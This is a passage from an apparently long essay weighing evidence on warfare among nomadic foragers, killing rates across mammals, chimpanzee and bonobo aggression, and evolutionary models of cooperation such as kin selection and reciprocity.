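The anthropologist Christopher Boehm tried to reduce these problems by choosing societies according to fixed criteria. They had to live from wild food, depend on nobody else for it, move about and have no ranks, as he thinks people did between 45,000 and 15,000 years ago. He started with 339 foraging societies and removed mounted hunters such as the Comanche, since nobody rode horses then, and settled peoples with ranks, such as the Kwakiutl of the north-west coast of North America. He also removed fur trappers, such as the boreal forest Cree, and peoples who exchange meat for farmers' grain, such as the African Pygmies. That left a little over 150 societies, from which he picked 49 for their geographic spread and the quality of the descriptions, preferring peoples studied soon after contact. Even so, 24 of the 49 are Arctic, and modern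 humans have lived in very cold places for only about 30,000 years.

Leaving out settled foragers greatly lowers any estimate of war, because nearly all of them fought. The main reason for leaving them out is that archaeologists have found little sign of settled, unequal foragers before about 40,000 years ago. Paul Roscoe, who studies New Guinea, replies that prehistoric foragers had the rich land to themselves and could have lived more densely than recent nomads do. Ten New Guinea peoples who lived in or beside wetlands averaged 0.8 people per square kilometre, about six times the density of a sample of nomads, and they seem to have been considerably more violent. Rising seas since the Ice Age may also have covered the coasts where settled people would most likely have lived. A sample of nomads may therefore understate prehistoric war by an unknown amount.

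Surveys of how many forager societies had war disagree for the same reason. Carol Ember found in 1978 that 90 percent of 31 hunter-gatherer societies had war more often than "rarely or never", but her sample included settled fishers and mounted hunters. A 1977 survey of 22 societies found war absent or rare in 73 percent. Of Boehm's 49 societies, 59 percent had conflict between bands, though many of these conflicts were single acts of revenge. The results also depend on how war is defined. The anthropologist Douglas Fry classed the Andaman Islanders as having no war because they didn't fight on a large scale, although they raided one another's camps at dawn.

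In Pinker's list of eight hunter-gatherer peoples, which came from Bowles, war caused an average of 14 percent of deaths. Only three of the eight meet Boehm's criteria. Two others, the Ache and the Hiwi of South America, suffered most of their war deaths in clashes with people from state societies who were moving onto their land. When Bowles later recalculated the average without the estimates that include such deaths, it fell to 11 percent. Ferguson objects more broadly to using small-scale farmers such as the Yanomamö of the Amazon as evidence about human evolution, because they farm and because, as Glowacki reports, states and colonisers had already affected them.

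### Who killed whom in 21 nomadic societies

Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, tried to avoid arguments about definitions by looking at individual killings. They chose 21 nomadic forager societies from a standard cross-cultural sample, using other researchers' ratings so that they could not pick convenient cases. They then recorded all 148 lethal events in the main early descriptions of these societies. The Tiwi of northern Australia accounted for 69, and three societies had none.

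| Kind of event | Tiwi | Other 20 societies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dispute | 24 | 50 | 74 |
| Feud between families | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Execution within the group | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Execution of outsiders | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Conflict between groups | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Accident or starvation cannibalism | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 69 | 79 | 148 |

In 55 percent of the lethal events with clear details, one person killed one other person. In ten of the 21 societies, no event involved more than one killer. Fry and Söderberg conclude that most killings among nomads were homicides and only a minority were acts of war. They had expected this because nomads live in small groups, have relatives in other camps, own little worth taking, have nobody who can order them to fight, and can usually move away from a conflict.

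The share of killings that were between groups depends on how one classifies them. Fry and Söderberg put it at 34 percent. Adding feuds and executions of outsiders raises it to 43 percent. Without the Tiwi, the same addition raises it from 15 to 27 percent. Glowacki reports that Raymond Hames removed unclear cases and got 51 percent. Fry and Söderberg also count events rather than deaths, and in 29 events several attackers killed at least two people. At least 54 percent of victims were killed by more than one attacker, although some of these killings were executions, or cases where a husband and a friend killed a wife's lover.

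Glowacki's main objection is that a society can practise war even if its ethnographer never describes a specific war death. The only lethal event recorded for the Yukaghir of Siberia was a case of cannibalism during a famine, but the book that reports it also describes watchmen posted against raids, an attack on sleeping warriors and the capture of girls. The main source on the Slave of Canada is 33 pages long, and its author wrote that nobody knew how these people had lived before contact. Murders may also be missing from such sources, but probably fewer than war deaths, because raids tended to stop when colonial governments arrived, while murders continued and informants could still name the victims.

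Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, adds that all the societies in the sample lived at least formally under a state, and that states try to stop wars other than their own. He also argues that the steady recent climate gave neighbours time to work out ways of keeping the peace, whereas Ice Age climate swings would have driven strangers into one another's territory. In his own sample of eight foraging peoples, the Tiwi have a below-average share of deaths from war. Fry and Söderberg's study doesn't adjust for population or the number of years covered, so the Tiwi may look extreme in it partly because their killings were recorded thoroughly. Fry and Söderberg (2014), in *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux*, in turn criticised the sampling and methods in this debate.

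### Foragers with forager neighbours

Prehistoric foragers lived next to other foragers, so the most relevant recent cases are nomadic foragers who also had foragers as neighbors. Wrangham and Glowacki (2012), in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, looked for every region where at least two nomadic foraging societies shared a border and had no contact with farmers, herders or states. They found seven: the Andaman Islands, Australia, Tasmania, Tierra del Fuego, western Alaska, Canada and the Great Lakes, and New Guinea. Little is known about the nomads of New Guinea. They report evidence of war between societies in every region they reviewed.

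This is good evidence that war doesn't require farming, but its strength varies. Some cases involve raids and massacres, while others involve only fear of strangers or avoidance of land near a border. According to one source on Tierra del Fuego, the Yahgan had no organised warfare, unlike their neighbours the Ona. The Canadian evidence includes eighteenth-century raids by the Cree, but Boehm excludes the boreal forest Cree because of their long involvement in the fur trade. The survey doesn't show how often any of these peoples fought.

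The Andaman records show two kinds of fighting, within societies and between them. Great Andaman had eleven societies of about 450 people each, divided into bands of 40 to 50. Bands of the same society hunted and feasted together and adopted one another's children. Sometimes they fell out and a raiding party killed one or two men, but then women led the two sides in making peace. The Bea and the Jarawa, two societies with different languages, never made peace. Even in that conflict, 13 recorded attacks killed only six of the people attacked. Neighbours could therefore be permanently at war and still lose few people to it in most years.

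### How often foragers killed

Thomson and Halstead found usable killing rates for eight of the societies on Boehm's list. These range from 6.6 per 100,000 people a year among the Hadza of Tanzania to 330 among the Murngin of northern Australia, with a median of 124. That is close to the 102 they calculated from skeletons, though both figures are too uncertain for the similarity to mean much. Small-scale farming societies had a median of 595. Their rough estimate for the whole world in the twentieth century, including both world wars, is 75, but they caution that modern medicine saves many people who would once have died of their wounds.

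Both ends of the forager range are doubtful. The Hadza figure leaves out any killings by neighbouring peoples. The Murngin figure is based on the work of the anthropologist Lloyd Warner, who counted 100 deaths in war over 20 years and doubled the number because he was sure he had missed some. Without the doubling, the Murngin rate would be about 165, still 25 times that of the Hadza.

War may account for much of the difference in violence between societies. Walker and Bailey (2013) collected 1,145 violent deaths from 44 societies in lowland South America. According to Thomson and Halstead, war caused the great majority of them. Violence caused 6 percent of deaths among the Tsimane, the only people in the sample without war, and at least 16 percent in every other society. But one society is weak evidence for a general rule, and many of the 44 societies farmed.

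Nomads can also have many killings without much war. Richard Lee documented 22 homicides among the !Kung of the Kalahari, who are often cited as a peaceful people. Two men whom Lee called dangerous and possibly psychotic committed six of them, and their victims' side killed both men in retaliation. Half of the 22 deaths were connected to these two men. Without police or chiefs, even a people that values gentleness highly may have few ways to stop a quarrel or a violent man before someone dies.

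### Aboriginal Australia

Australia is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that nomads rarely fight wars. Nobody farmed there before Europeans arrived in 1788, and only the far north had regular dealings with farmers from elsewhere. *Vanished Wars of Australia* (Darmangeat, 2019) gathers 165 reports of fights between Aboriginal groups from 1803 to 1951, leaving out attacks aimed at a single wrongdoer. At least ten people died in 32 of these fights, and at most two died in 86. Surprise attacks were far deadlier than open battles. Twelve of the 29 ambushes and raids killed ten or more people, compared with three of the 92 battles. The usual causes were revenge and disputes over women, and hardly any fights were about land or food.

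Most of the deadliest reports come from settlers, officials and castaways rather than anthropologists, and 21 of the 32 date from between 1820 and 1845, when smallpox and the loss of land were destroying Aboriginal societies. That destruction may have caused some of the fighting. Darmangeat judges the reports reliable as a whole, but not all of them. In one of the most widely cited reports, a party of 50 or 60 men killed 80 to 100 people at Irbmangkara in 1875. The account appeared in print 94 years later, and most of its details could have come only from attackers whom avengers supposedly killed soon afterwards.

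In *War and peace among the Australian Aborigines*, Helbling (2026) accepts that the Irbmangkara massacre happened but classifies it as an execution rather than war, because the attackers were punishing a religious offence. Under the definition used here, it would be war regardless of the motive. Much of the dispute over whether nomads were peaceful is about how to define war.

Helbling's stronger point is that Australia had two kinds of society. In the Western Desert, people lived in mobile groups of 15 to 25. In Arnhem Land, on the northern coast, people lived on fish, stayed in one place in groups of around 100, and fought frequent wars. Two of the three Australian peoples in Thomson and Halstead's sample, the Murngin and the Gidjingali, lived in Arnhem Land. If Helbling is right, these two should not count as nomads, and removing them would lower the median rate for the six peoples left.

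But the desert was not peaceful. Helbling puts violent deaths there at 6 to 7 percent of all deaths. At the death rate that Thomson and Halstead use for foragers, that is about 180 to 210 killings per 100,000 people a year, well above their median. In 1905, during a long drought, groups of the Warlpiri moved to water holes at Tanami that belonged to the Waringari, and about twenty people on each side died. The anthropologist who recorded the fighting called it a pitched battle, while Helbling thinks it was more likely a series of brawls between people with old scores to settle, but offers little direct evidence. Soon afterwards the two peoples held ceremonies together, and they seem to have shared the water ever since. In another drought twenty years later, Warlpiri refugees went to Tennant Creek, where relations with the owners had also been rather hostile. The owners let them stay and the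 two peoples arranged marriages, so scarcity doesn't always lead to war, even between unfriendly neighbours.

### Sharing, trade and peacemaking

Nomadic foragers cooperate a great deal in daily life. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft describes a strong emphasis on sharing valued food and property, open access to resources, and wide networks of kin, namesakes and trading partners that link people both within and between groups. Lee (2019), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, adds shared childcare.

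Much of this cooperation is with people who are not close relatives. Kim Hill and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2011 that in 32 present-day foraging societies, most members of a camp were genetically unrelated. Both men and women might stay with their parents or move away, and adult brothers and sisters often lived in the same camp. A person could therefore have relatives and old companions in several camps. Fry and Söderberg think such ties dampen hostility between groups, since people who attacked a neighbouring camp might well kill their own relatives. The !Kung and desert Australian cases show that these ties protect people better from raids by neighbouring groups than from violent quarrels within their own group.

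Some projects needed far more people than one camp could supply. Boyd and Richerson's 2022 review of small mobile foraging societies describes people holding large communal hunts, building shared structures and working together to make the land more productive. It also covers alliances, trade and war.

Exchange over long distances may be very old. Glowacki cites evidence that people were obtaining stone for tools from far away about 300,000 years ago. In southern and eastern Africa, an exchange of eggshell beads that began about 50,000 years ago spanned more than 3,000 kilometres. Neither find proves that strangers traded peacefully, because people can carry goods with them when they move. But a network as large as the bead exchange would be hard to explain if every group attacked its neighbours on sight.

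Foragers also had customs for ending fights. In the Andaman ceremony, the group that had attacked last hosted the other. The visitors acted out their anger, and then both sides wept together, exchanged weapons and gifts, and camped in the same place for a few days. Among the Ona, men from each side shot blunted arrows at their enemies and then resumed friendly relations. The Warlpiri met some of their enemies for ceremonies and trade between raids. People would be unlikely to develop such customs unless fighting kept recurring and peace was worth the effort.

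Peace often depended on knowing who the other party was. In north-east Queensland, a traveller could cross another group's land with a message stick but risked death without one. In the Western Desert, people who needed water expected their neighbours to let them drink if they asked. The Tiwi, who lived on islands, killed or drove off outsiders who landed. Foragers cooperated with other groups, sometimes generously, but much more readily with people they could identify and would probably meet again than with strangers.

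### What both views have to accept

The evidence rules out a past in which nomads had no war, unless one defines war so narrowly that raids and massacres don't count. People who hold the shallow-roots view can still argue that settled life made war more common and more deadly. Most comparisons support that claim, including the gap between foragers and small farmers in Thomson and Halstead's rates.

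War is probably older than farming, as defenders of deep roots say. Their view doesn't require war to have been frequent, because, as Bowles and Glowacki both argue, even occasional raids could affect which people left descendants. But the record doesn't support the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc's description of forager war as "pervasive, constant, and deadly". In *Pacifying Hunter-Gatherers*, Hames (2019) accuses the shallow-roots side of playing down forager war, but also thinks its critics overlook the fact that neighbouring bands usually managed to live peaceably. Hames considers this ability one of the main evolutionary changes in the human line.

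Neither view explains why foragers differed so much from one another. Crowding is the most obvious possible explanation. In *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life*, Dunbar (2022) finds that homicide among hunter-gatherers rises steadily with the size of the living group. For war, one comparison of 30 foraging societies found a link to population density, but a comparison of 87 societies of various kinds and two studies of Aboriginal Australia found none.

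Culture also matters. The explorer Knud Rasmussen, who crossed the North American Arctic in the 1920s, found that Inuit in the west trained young men for war and admired good killers, while those in the east had no such training and admired good hunters. Within a few decades, as states absorbed them, the western groups too had become very peaceful. This happened far too quickly to have been caused by a change in inherited intelligence.

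## Whether more intelligent species cooperate more

Differences in inherited intelligence probably don't explain why some human societies fought more than others. Species differ in intelligence far more than societies do, so comparing species is a better test of whether intelligence tends to produce cooperation. If it does, cleverer animals should help their own kind more and kill them less. Most of the evidence doesn't fit this prediction. Primates are among the cleverest mammals, yet they kill one another more often than most mammals do. Chimpanzees and bonobos are about equally clever, but researchers have reported killings between groups only in chimpanzees.

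### Killing across the mammals

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species, about a fifth of the total. For each species, they calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species. The average was 0.3 percent, and around 60 percent of the species had no recorded deaths of this kind.

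Gómez and colleagues then used the mammal family tree to estimate how often extinct ancestors killed one another. The method assumes that species tend to resemble their relatives, so it estimates an ancestor's rate as a kind of weighted average of the rates in living species, with the nearest relatives counting most. It can also predict a living species' rate from its place in the tree. When they left *Homo sapiens* out of the data and predicted its rate this way, they got 2 percent of human deaths caused by other humans. Allowing for humans living in groups and defending territory raised the prediction only from 1.9 to 2.1 percent.

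Pagel (2016), in *Lethal violence deep in the human lineage*, a commentary on the study, lists the estimates for several ancestors.

| Place in the family tree | Share of deaths due to own species |
|---|---|
| Ancestor of all mammals | 0.3% |
| Ancestor of primates, rodents and hares | 1.1% |
| Ancestor of primates and tree shrews | 2.3% |
| Ancestor of the apes | 1.8% |
| *Homo sapiens* (predicted) | 2.0% |

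Most of the rise came before primates had large brains. The ancestor they share with tree shrews was small and had a small brain, so the rise isn't evidence that intelligence makes animals more violent. The fall from 2.3 to 1.8 percent in the apes fits the claim that more intelligent species cooperate more, but it is slight.

The rate at which individual species kill their own kind doesn't track intelligence either. Meerkats have the highest rate on the list, at 19.4 percent of deaths, followed by a monkey called Schmidt's guenon at 18.2 percent (Johnston, 2016). Engelhaupt (2016) reports in *How Human Violence Stacks Up Against Other Killer Animals* that some lemurs, which have smaller brains for their size than monkeys do, reach 17 percent. Whales and rabbits rarely kill their own kind, though whales have some of the largest brains of any animal.

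Gómez and colleagues didn't test intelligence, but they found that species that live in groups kill their own kind more than solitary species do, and that territorial species kill more than non-territorial ones. This fits poorly with Agüera y Arcas's account, in which group life produces both intelligence and cooperation. Animals that live together meet more often, so they have more chances both to help and to kill one another. Meerkats, for example, take turns watching for predators and help rear one another's pups, but they also often kill pups.

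### Objections to the 2 percent

The predicted 2 percent is close to the 1.9 percent of pre-farming skeletons on which Thomson and Halstead found signs of a violent death, but the two figures measure different things. Gómez and colleagues counted almost every way one animal can cause another's death, including infanticide, cannibalism and mothers abandoning their young. The primatologist Richard Wrangham told Engelhaupt that in chimpanzees and other primates that kill each other, most victims are infants, while humans often kill adults. Wrangham counts only a few other mammals in this "adult-killing club", among them wolves, lions and spotted hyenas. All three live in groups whose members hunt or fight together.

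The skeletons also understate human killing. Thomson and Halstead conclude that people before farming killed each other significantly more often than the family tree predicts. They suspect this is because human fights are unusually likely to end in a death, not because humans fight unusually often. Weapons and planning are plausible reasons, and both depend on intelligence. If so, intelligence would have made people more dangerous to each other without making them more hostile.

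The animal data have gaps too. Richard Connor, who studies dolphins, points out that a dolphin could swim away from a fight looking unhurt and then die of internal bleeding, so the low rates for whales and dolphins may partly reflect how hard they are to observe. Ferguson, the anthropologist who argues that there was a time before war, accepts that humans have long been able to kill but denies that the study is evidence of an inborn inclination to kill. In comments published in Horgan's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson adds that the figures cover all killing, not only war, but takes the low prehistoric rates as evidence against the idea that humans have always had wars. Pagel replies to the point about inclination that animals living in the same conditions for millions of years usually adapt to them genetically. That is plausible, but it is an argument from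 how evolution usually works, and the study has no genetic data.

A newer survey, *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026), separates the kinds of aggression that Gómez and colleagues combined. It covers 100 group-living primate species, including humans. Researchers had seen adults kill adults of other groups in 22 percent of the species, adults of their own group in 19 percent, and infants in 65 percent. Species with one kind of killing were moderately more likely to have the others. But species whose members often threaten, chase or hit each other were not clearly more likely to kill.

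Majolo and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Cowl and Shultz that linked large brains and large groups in primates to high rates of agonism, a term that covers threats and submission as well as fights. Taken alone, that would count against the idea that clever animals get along better. But a species can quarrel constantly and seldom kill, so counting quarrels may not be a good way to measure cooperation. Majolo and colleagues note that killing an adult is risky and works best when the attackers cooperate, plan where to strike and greatly outnumber the victim. Attacking this way takes some intelligence.

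### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, and they are equally close. They have brains of similar size and do about equally well on most tests of problem-solving. If intelligence determined how violent a species was, the two would be about equally violent.

*Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) compiles five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. Researchers saw 58 of the 152 killings in these records and inferred the rest from other evidence. That is about eight killings per chimpanzee community, and at the same rate four bonobo communities would have had about 34. Researchers have spent less time watching bonobos, but even with a quarter as much observation, we would expect eight or nine killings. Ferguson wrote in 2016 that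 nobody had recorded a bonobo killing another bonobo, and in 2024 Glowacki knew of no killings between bonobo groups.

Wilson and colleagues found that killing rates among chimpanzees were unrelated to their measures of human impact, although some critics had suggested that people made chimpanzees violent by feeding them or clearing their forests. The researchers favour an adaptive explanation, in which killers gain better access to food or mates. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's announcement of the study describes killing as a way to eliminate rivals when the risk to the killers is low. Ferguson disputes that the violence is adaptive, as Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive* reports. Chimpanzees in eastern Africa generally kill members of other groups more often than those at Taï in the west, and nobody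 knows whether the reason is biology, food or the number of males.

Bonobos are less gentle than their reputation suggests. Glowacki cites a 2024 study by Mouginot and colleagues, which found that male bonobos are aggressive towards other males more often than male chimpanzees are. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Meetings between bonobo groups can also turn violent. At Lomako, 35 percent of meetings involved physical aggression, and at Kokolopori, 15 percent ended with injuries. At LuiKotale, researchers recorded 19 meetings in three months, and in almost half of them large coalitions attacked members of the other group.

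But bonobo groups also cooperate in ways that chimpanzee groups don't. Samuni and Surbeck reported in 2023 that members of different groups groomed each other and shared food over sustained periods. Some groups merge for a while when they meet and look for food together, according to *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees*. Bonobos therefore fight often but rarely if ever kill, and their groups tolerate each other, as one would expect if mild and lethal aggression evolve largely separately.

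The usual explanations for the difference involve food and sex rather than intelligence. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* describes one in which bonobo forests have more food and a steadier supply, so females can stay together all year and form coalitions against aggressive males. Female bonobos are also sexually receptive for more of their lives, so males may have less to gain from taking females from their neighbours. Researchers haven't settled which of these matters most. If any of these explanations is right, differences in food or sexual receptivity led two species of similar intelligence to treat their neighbours very differently.

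### A chimpanzee community that split

Cooperation between clever animals can collapse quickly, as it did among the chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda. Ngogo had one of the largest chimpanzee communities on record, with 150 to 200 members. For two decades its members moved freely between smaller parties and kept up ties across the whole community. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* reports that several adult males who may have linked the two halves died in 2014. A year later the top of the male hierarchy changed, and the two halves began to avoid each other. By 2018 they were separate groups with separate territories, a Western group of 83 and a Central group of 107.

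The Western chimpanzees then began killing the Central ones. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) reports 24 attacks between 2018 and 2024, which killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants. The adult deaths alone come to roughly 900 per 100,000 chimpanzees a year in the Central group, about seven times the median for the nomadic foragers in Thomson and Halstead's sample. This rate comes from an exceptional conflict and shouldn't stand for chimpanzees in general. Genetic evidence suggests that communities split permanently only about once in 500 years. The one earlier report of a split, from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, is disputed partly because researchers had fed the chimpanzees there, whereas nobody fed those at Ngogo.

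Hall based part of the hopeful argument on Axelrod's finding that agents who recognise one another and meet repeatedly can prosper by cooperating. The Ngogo chimpanzees had known each other for years, and some had faced outsiders together, but this did not stop them from killing each other once they belonged to different groups.

The anthropologist Aaron Sandel, who led the study (Sandel, He and colleagues 2026, in *Science*), also argues that if shifting relationships are enough to divide chimpanzees, which have no language, ethnicity or ideology, then cultural differences may matter less in human wars than people think. That is possible, but what is enough to divide chimpanzees need not be the main cause of human wars. Sandel warns against calling the conflict a civil war. John Mitani, who has studied these chimpanzees since 1995, also disagrees with people who liken the conflict to human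 ones (Dunn 2026, *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*).

### What the common ancestor was like

Humans last shared an ancestor with chimpanzees and bonobos six to nine million years ago, and we cannot tell from either living species how that ancestor behaved. Supporters of the deep-roots view often assume that it behaved like a chimpanzee, while their opponents reply that it may have been more like a bonobo.

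If the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos killed its neighbours, only bonobos have changed since, whereas if it didn't, chimpanzees and humans must each have started killing separately. One change is simpler than two, which slightly favours an ancestor that killed. But chimpanzees and bonobos separated only 1.5 to 2.5 million years ago and already behave very differently, so this kind of behaviour can change fast and could have appeared and disappeared several times in each line. Many researchers think the ancestor was unlike any of the three species alive today.

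The fossil evidence is also inconclusive. Ferguson points to *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which lived about 4.4 million years ago and may have been a human ancestor. Its teeth have almost none of the features associated with fighting between males, and males were only slightly larger than females. *Killing conspecific adults in mammals* (Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías, 2021) lends this some support. It found that males tend to kill other adults of their own species where the sexes differ in size and where animals have evolved weapons for fighting rivals of their own sex. But modern humans also have small canine teeth, and they kill other adults more often than most mammals do.

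The uncertainty about the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos matters less for the claim about intelligence than for the debate about war, because chimpanzees and bonobos are similarly intelligent but treat their neighbours very differently.

### Clever loners and simple cooperators

Octopuses, which mostly live alone, can open jars, find their way through mazes and learn to tell shapes apart. They have about 500 million neurons, far more than most other invertebrates. Few octopuses live longer than a couple of years, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so the young have no parents to learn from.

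Orangutans are a more relevant example than octopuses because they are great apes. They do about as well as chimpanzees on many cognitive tests, but adults spend most of their time alone or with dependent young. Although they aren't especially prone to killing one another, they help one another much less than chimpanzees do. Intelligence alone evidently doesn't lead an animal to live with others and help them.

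Ants show that animals can cooperate closely without much general intelligence. A worker ant has roughly 250,000 neurons in its brain and little ability to handle situations unlike those its ancestors faced. Yet ants build nests, raise one another's young, and in some species grow fungus for food on a scale that needs thousands of workers. They cooperate partly because the workers in a colony are usually close relatives.

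If the colony is the intelligent agent and the ants are only its parts, then workers helping each other is like cells cooperating in a body. The fair test would be how colonies treat other colonies, and they often treat them badly. *Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals in the fitness consequences* (Morris-Drake, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) describes conflict with outside groups as widespread in nature, from primates to ants. Glowacki lists some ants alongside wolves, meerkats, chimpanzees and humans as animals that form coalitions to kill members of other groups.

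These cases suggest that intelligence increases cooperation only among animals that already depend on a group. They don't refute the broader claim that intelligence tends to increase cooperation, since a tendency can have exceptions.

### Why related species are not independent cases

Several other intelligent animals better fit the claim that more intelligent species cooperate more. Elephants, dolphins, crows and parrots mostly live in complex societies, and many of them help companions. But related species are not independent evidence, so simply counting the species on each side can't test the claim.

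Suppose researchers compared 50 primate species with 50 bat species and found that the primates had larger brains and killed each other more. The primates could have inherited both traits from one ancestor, and the bats the opposite traits from another. The two traits might then have changed together only once, perhaps by coincidence, so the 100 species would not be 100 independent observations of a link. The same problem would affect a survey that found more intelligent species to be more cooperative.

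Gómez and colleagues used Pagel's lambda to measure how strongly related species resemble one another in their killing rates. Lambda is 0 if close relatives are no more alike than distant ones, and 1 if they are as alike as they would be had the trait drifted at random down the family tree. Under pure drift, two species that shared 90 of the last 100 million years of ancestry would have an expected correlation of 0.9. Lambda for killing rates was about 0.6, and multiplying 0.9 by 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.54. A second species from the same branch therefore adds some information, but less than an unrelated one would. Another measure, Blomberg's K, equals 1 under pure drift and was only 0.09 here, so the family resemblance may be weaker than lambda implies.

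Statistical models can allow for this resemblance, and Gómez and colleagues used one when they tested the effects of group life and territory. But such models can't separate the effects of traits that changed together on a single branch. All humans count as one case because they belong to one lineage, which became both unusually intelligent and unusually cooperative. That lineage also acquired language, shared childcare and deadly weapons, any of which could have caused the cooperation.

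Lineages that evolved high intelligence separately are more useful, because each is an independent test. Elephants, dolphins and crows are evidence for a link between intelligence and cooperation, and octopuses are evidence against it. But a link would not show which came first. Living in groups may have led to intelligence in elephants and dolphins, as perhaps it did in humans.

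## What made humans cooperate

If group life came before high intelligence in humans, as Agüera y Arcas thinks, something other than intelligence must have held the first groups together. Biologists and anthropologists have proposed several causes, and most of them probably played some part. Each works only under particular conditions, such as having relatives nearby or meeting the same people again.

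Suppose that helping reduces the helper's surviving offspring by *c* and increases someone else's by *b*. If *b* is larger than *c*, a group in which everyone helps will do better than one in which nobody does. But within a mixed group, people who accept help and give none do best, so natural selection should gradually remove the helpers. This is a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do worse if none cooperate. Helping can evolve only if enough of the benefit comes back to the helper or goes to others who carry the same genes.

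### Helping relatives

Kin selection works through shared genes. A gene that makes its carrier help a sister can spread even if the carrier has fewer children, because the sister may carry a copy. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, such help can evolve when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is relatedness, roughly the chance that two individuals share a gene through recent common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If help costs 1 and is worth 3 to the person who gets it, helping a full sibling passes the test (1.5 is more than 1), but helping a half-sibling (0.75) or a cousin (0.375) does not. A cousin would have to gain more than eight times what the helper loses.

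Animals can direct help to relatives without calculating any of this, either by staying near where they were born, so that most of their neighbours are relatives, or by recognising kin and favouring them. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) describes a large body of evidence that relatedness matters. In humans, relatedness can explain much of the help within families but much less of the sharing in forager camps, where Hill and colleagues found that most members were not close relatives.

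### Meeting the same people again

Unrelated people can still gain by exchanging favours. Suppose two people can help each other repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *w* that they will meet again. One of the strategies in Axelrod's experiments, tit-for-tat, helps in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. Two tit-for-tat players each gain *b* − *c* in every round, and the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*). A player who never helps gets *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore pays better when

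(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, helping is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting again is above one third, which means an average of more than 1.5 meetings. If the benefit is only 1.05 and the cost is still 1, the chance must be above about 0.95, which means an average of more than 21 meetings. If the benefit is no larger than the cost, no number of future meetings makes helping worthwhile.

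The two partners may also gain different amounts. If a weak partner gets 3 from a strong one but can give only 1.05 in return, and each loses 1 by helping, the weak partner has reason to cooperate once *w*, the chance of meeting again, passes one third. The strong one has no reason to until *w* passes 0.95, so the exchange lasts only if *w* is high enough for the partner who gains less. Even that threshold is too low if the strong partner can take what it wants by force, because the formula assumes that a cheat gets nothing once the other partner stops helping.

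Mistakes cause a further problem. If one tit-for-tat player accidentally fails to help, the other retaliates, and the two can go on punishing each other for a long time. A more forgiving version sometimes helps a partner who has just cheated. It can do this with a probability of up to 1 − *c*/*b* without inviting exploitation. A partner with less to offer can therefore be forgiven less often, up to two times in three when the benefit is 3 but only about one time in twenty when it is 1.05.

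The formula shows when helping can survive among people who already return favours, but not how it starts. A lone tit-for-tat player among people who never help loses *c* with every new partner and gets nothing back. The first exchanges may have been between relatives, who had some reason to help even without repayment.

Foragers often had much to gain from sharing food. A hunter who has killed a large animal can't eat all of it before it spoils, so the last few kilograms are worth far more to a hungry neighbour than to the hunter. On another day the neighbour may have meat to share. This sharing is a form of insurance, and it works best when people's luck varies and they expect to meet again.

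### Reputation and choice of partners

People can also benefit from helping someone who will never repay them, if others hear about it and treat them better as a result. In a simple model, this works when the probability of knowing another person's reputation is greater than *c*/*b*. The thresholds are the same as before, one third for a benefit of 3 and about 0.95 for a benefit of 1.05. Gossip makes these thresholds easier to pass because people can learn about one another without being cheated first.

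Reputation matters even more when people can choose whom to hunt, live or raise children with, because a stingy person then loses partners as well as favours. This works only if people need partners, have others to choose from, and are free to leave. Nomadic foragers usually met all three conditions, since they could move to another camp and few could live alone for long.

In 2000, Michael Gurven and colleagues found evidence that people favor generous partners. Among the Ache of Paraguay, those who had produced and shared more than average received more food, from more people, when they were ill or injured. But a later six-year study of the Hadza by Kristopher Smith and colleagues suggests that partner choice is only part of the explanation for cooperation. Some camps shared more than others, but people who changed camps tended to give about as much as their new camp-mates. If generous people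 had just been seeking one another out, their generosity should have stayed more constant. Local custom seems to matter at least as much as partner choice.

### Coalitions against bullies

Among chimpanzees, a strong male with a few allies can dominate a community. Boehm, an anthropologist who compared foraging societies, argued that foragers reversed this arrangement by joining forces against anyone who tried to dominate the camp. They began with mockery and criticism, went on to shunning or moving away, and as a last resort killed the offender. Boehm found reports of executions in about half of the roughly 50 foraging societies in his sample.

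Punishing a bully is itself a social dilemma, because everyone gains but whoever confronts the bully may get hurt. Acting together makes each person safer. In one !Kung case recorded by Richard Lee, the men of a community shot a repeat killer with poisoned arrows, and then women and men stabbed the body with spears. Because so many people took part, the dead man's relatives had no single person to blame.

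A coalition can restrain a bully only if he is not too strong for its members to defeat. Weapons helped, since even a weak person can kill a sleeping man with a spear. Language probably helped too, because people planning to attack a dangerous man need to know who is on their side. A bully with enough guards, or one others could not hurt, would have little to fear from a coalition.

Nobody knows how often foragers carried out executions. Fry and Söderberg recorded few within groups, but foragers living under colonial rule had good reason to hide them. A few executions could frighten many people into behaving well, but they would change the population's genes only slowly.

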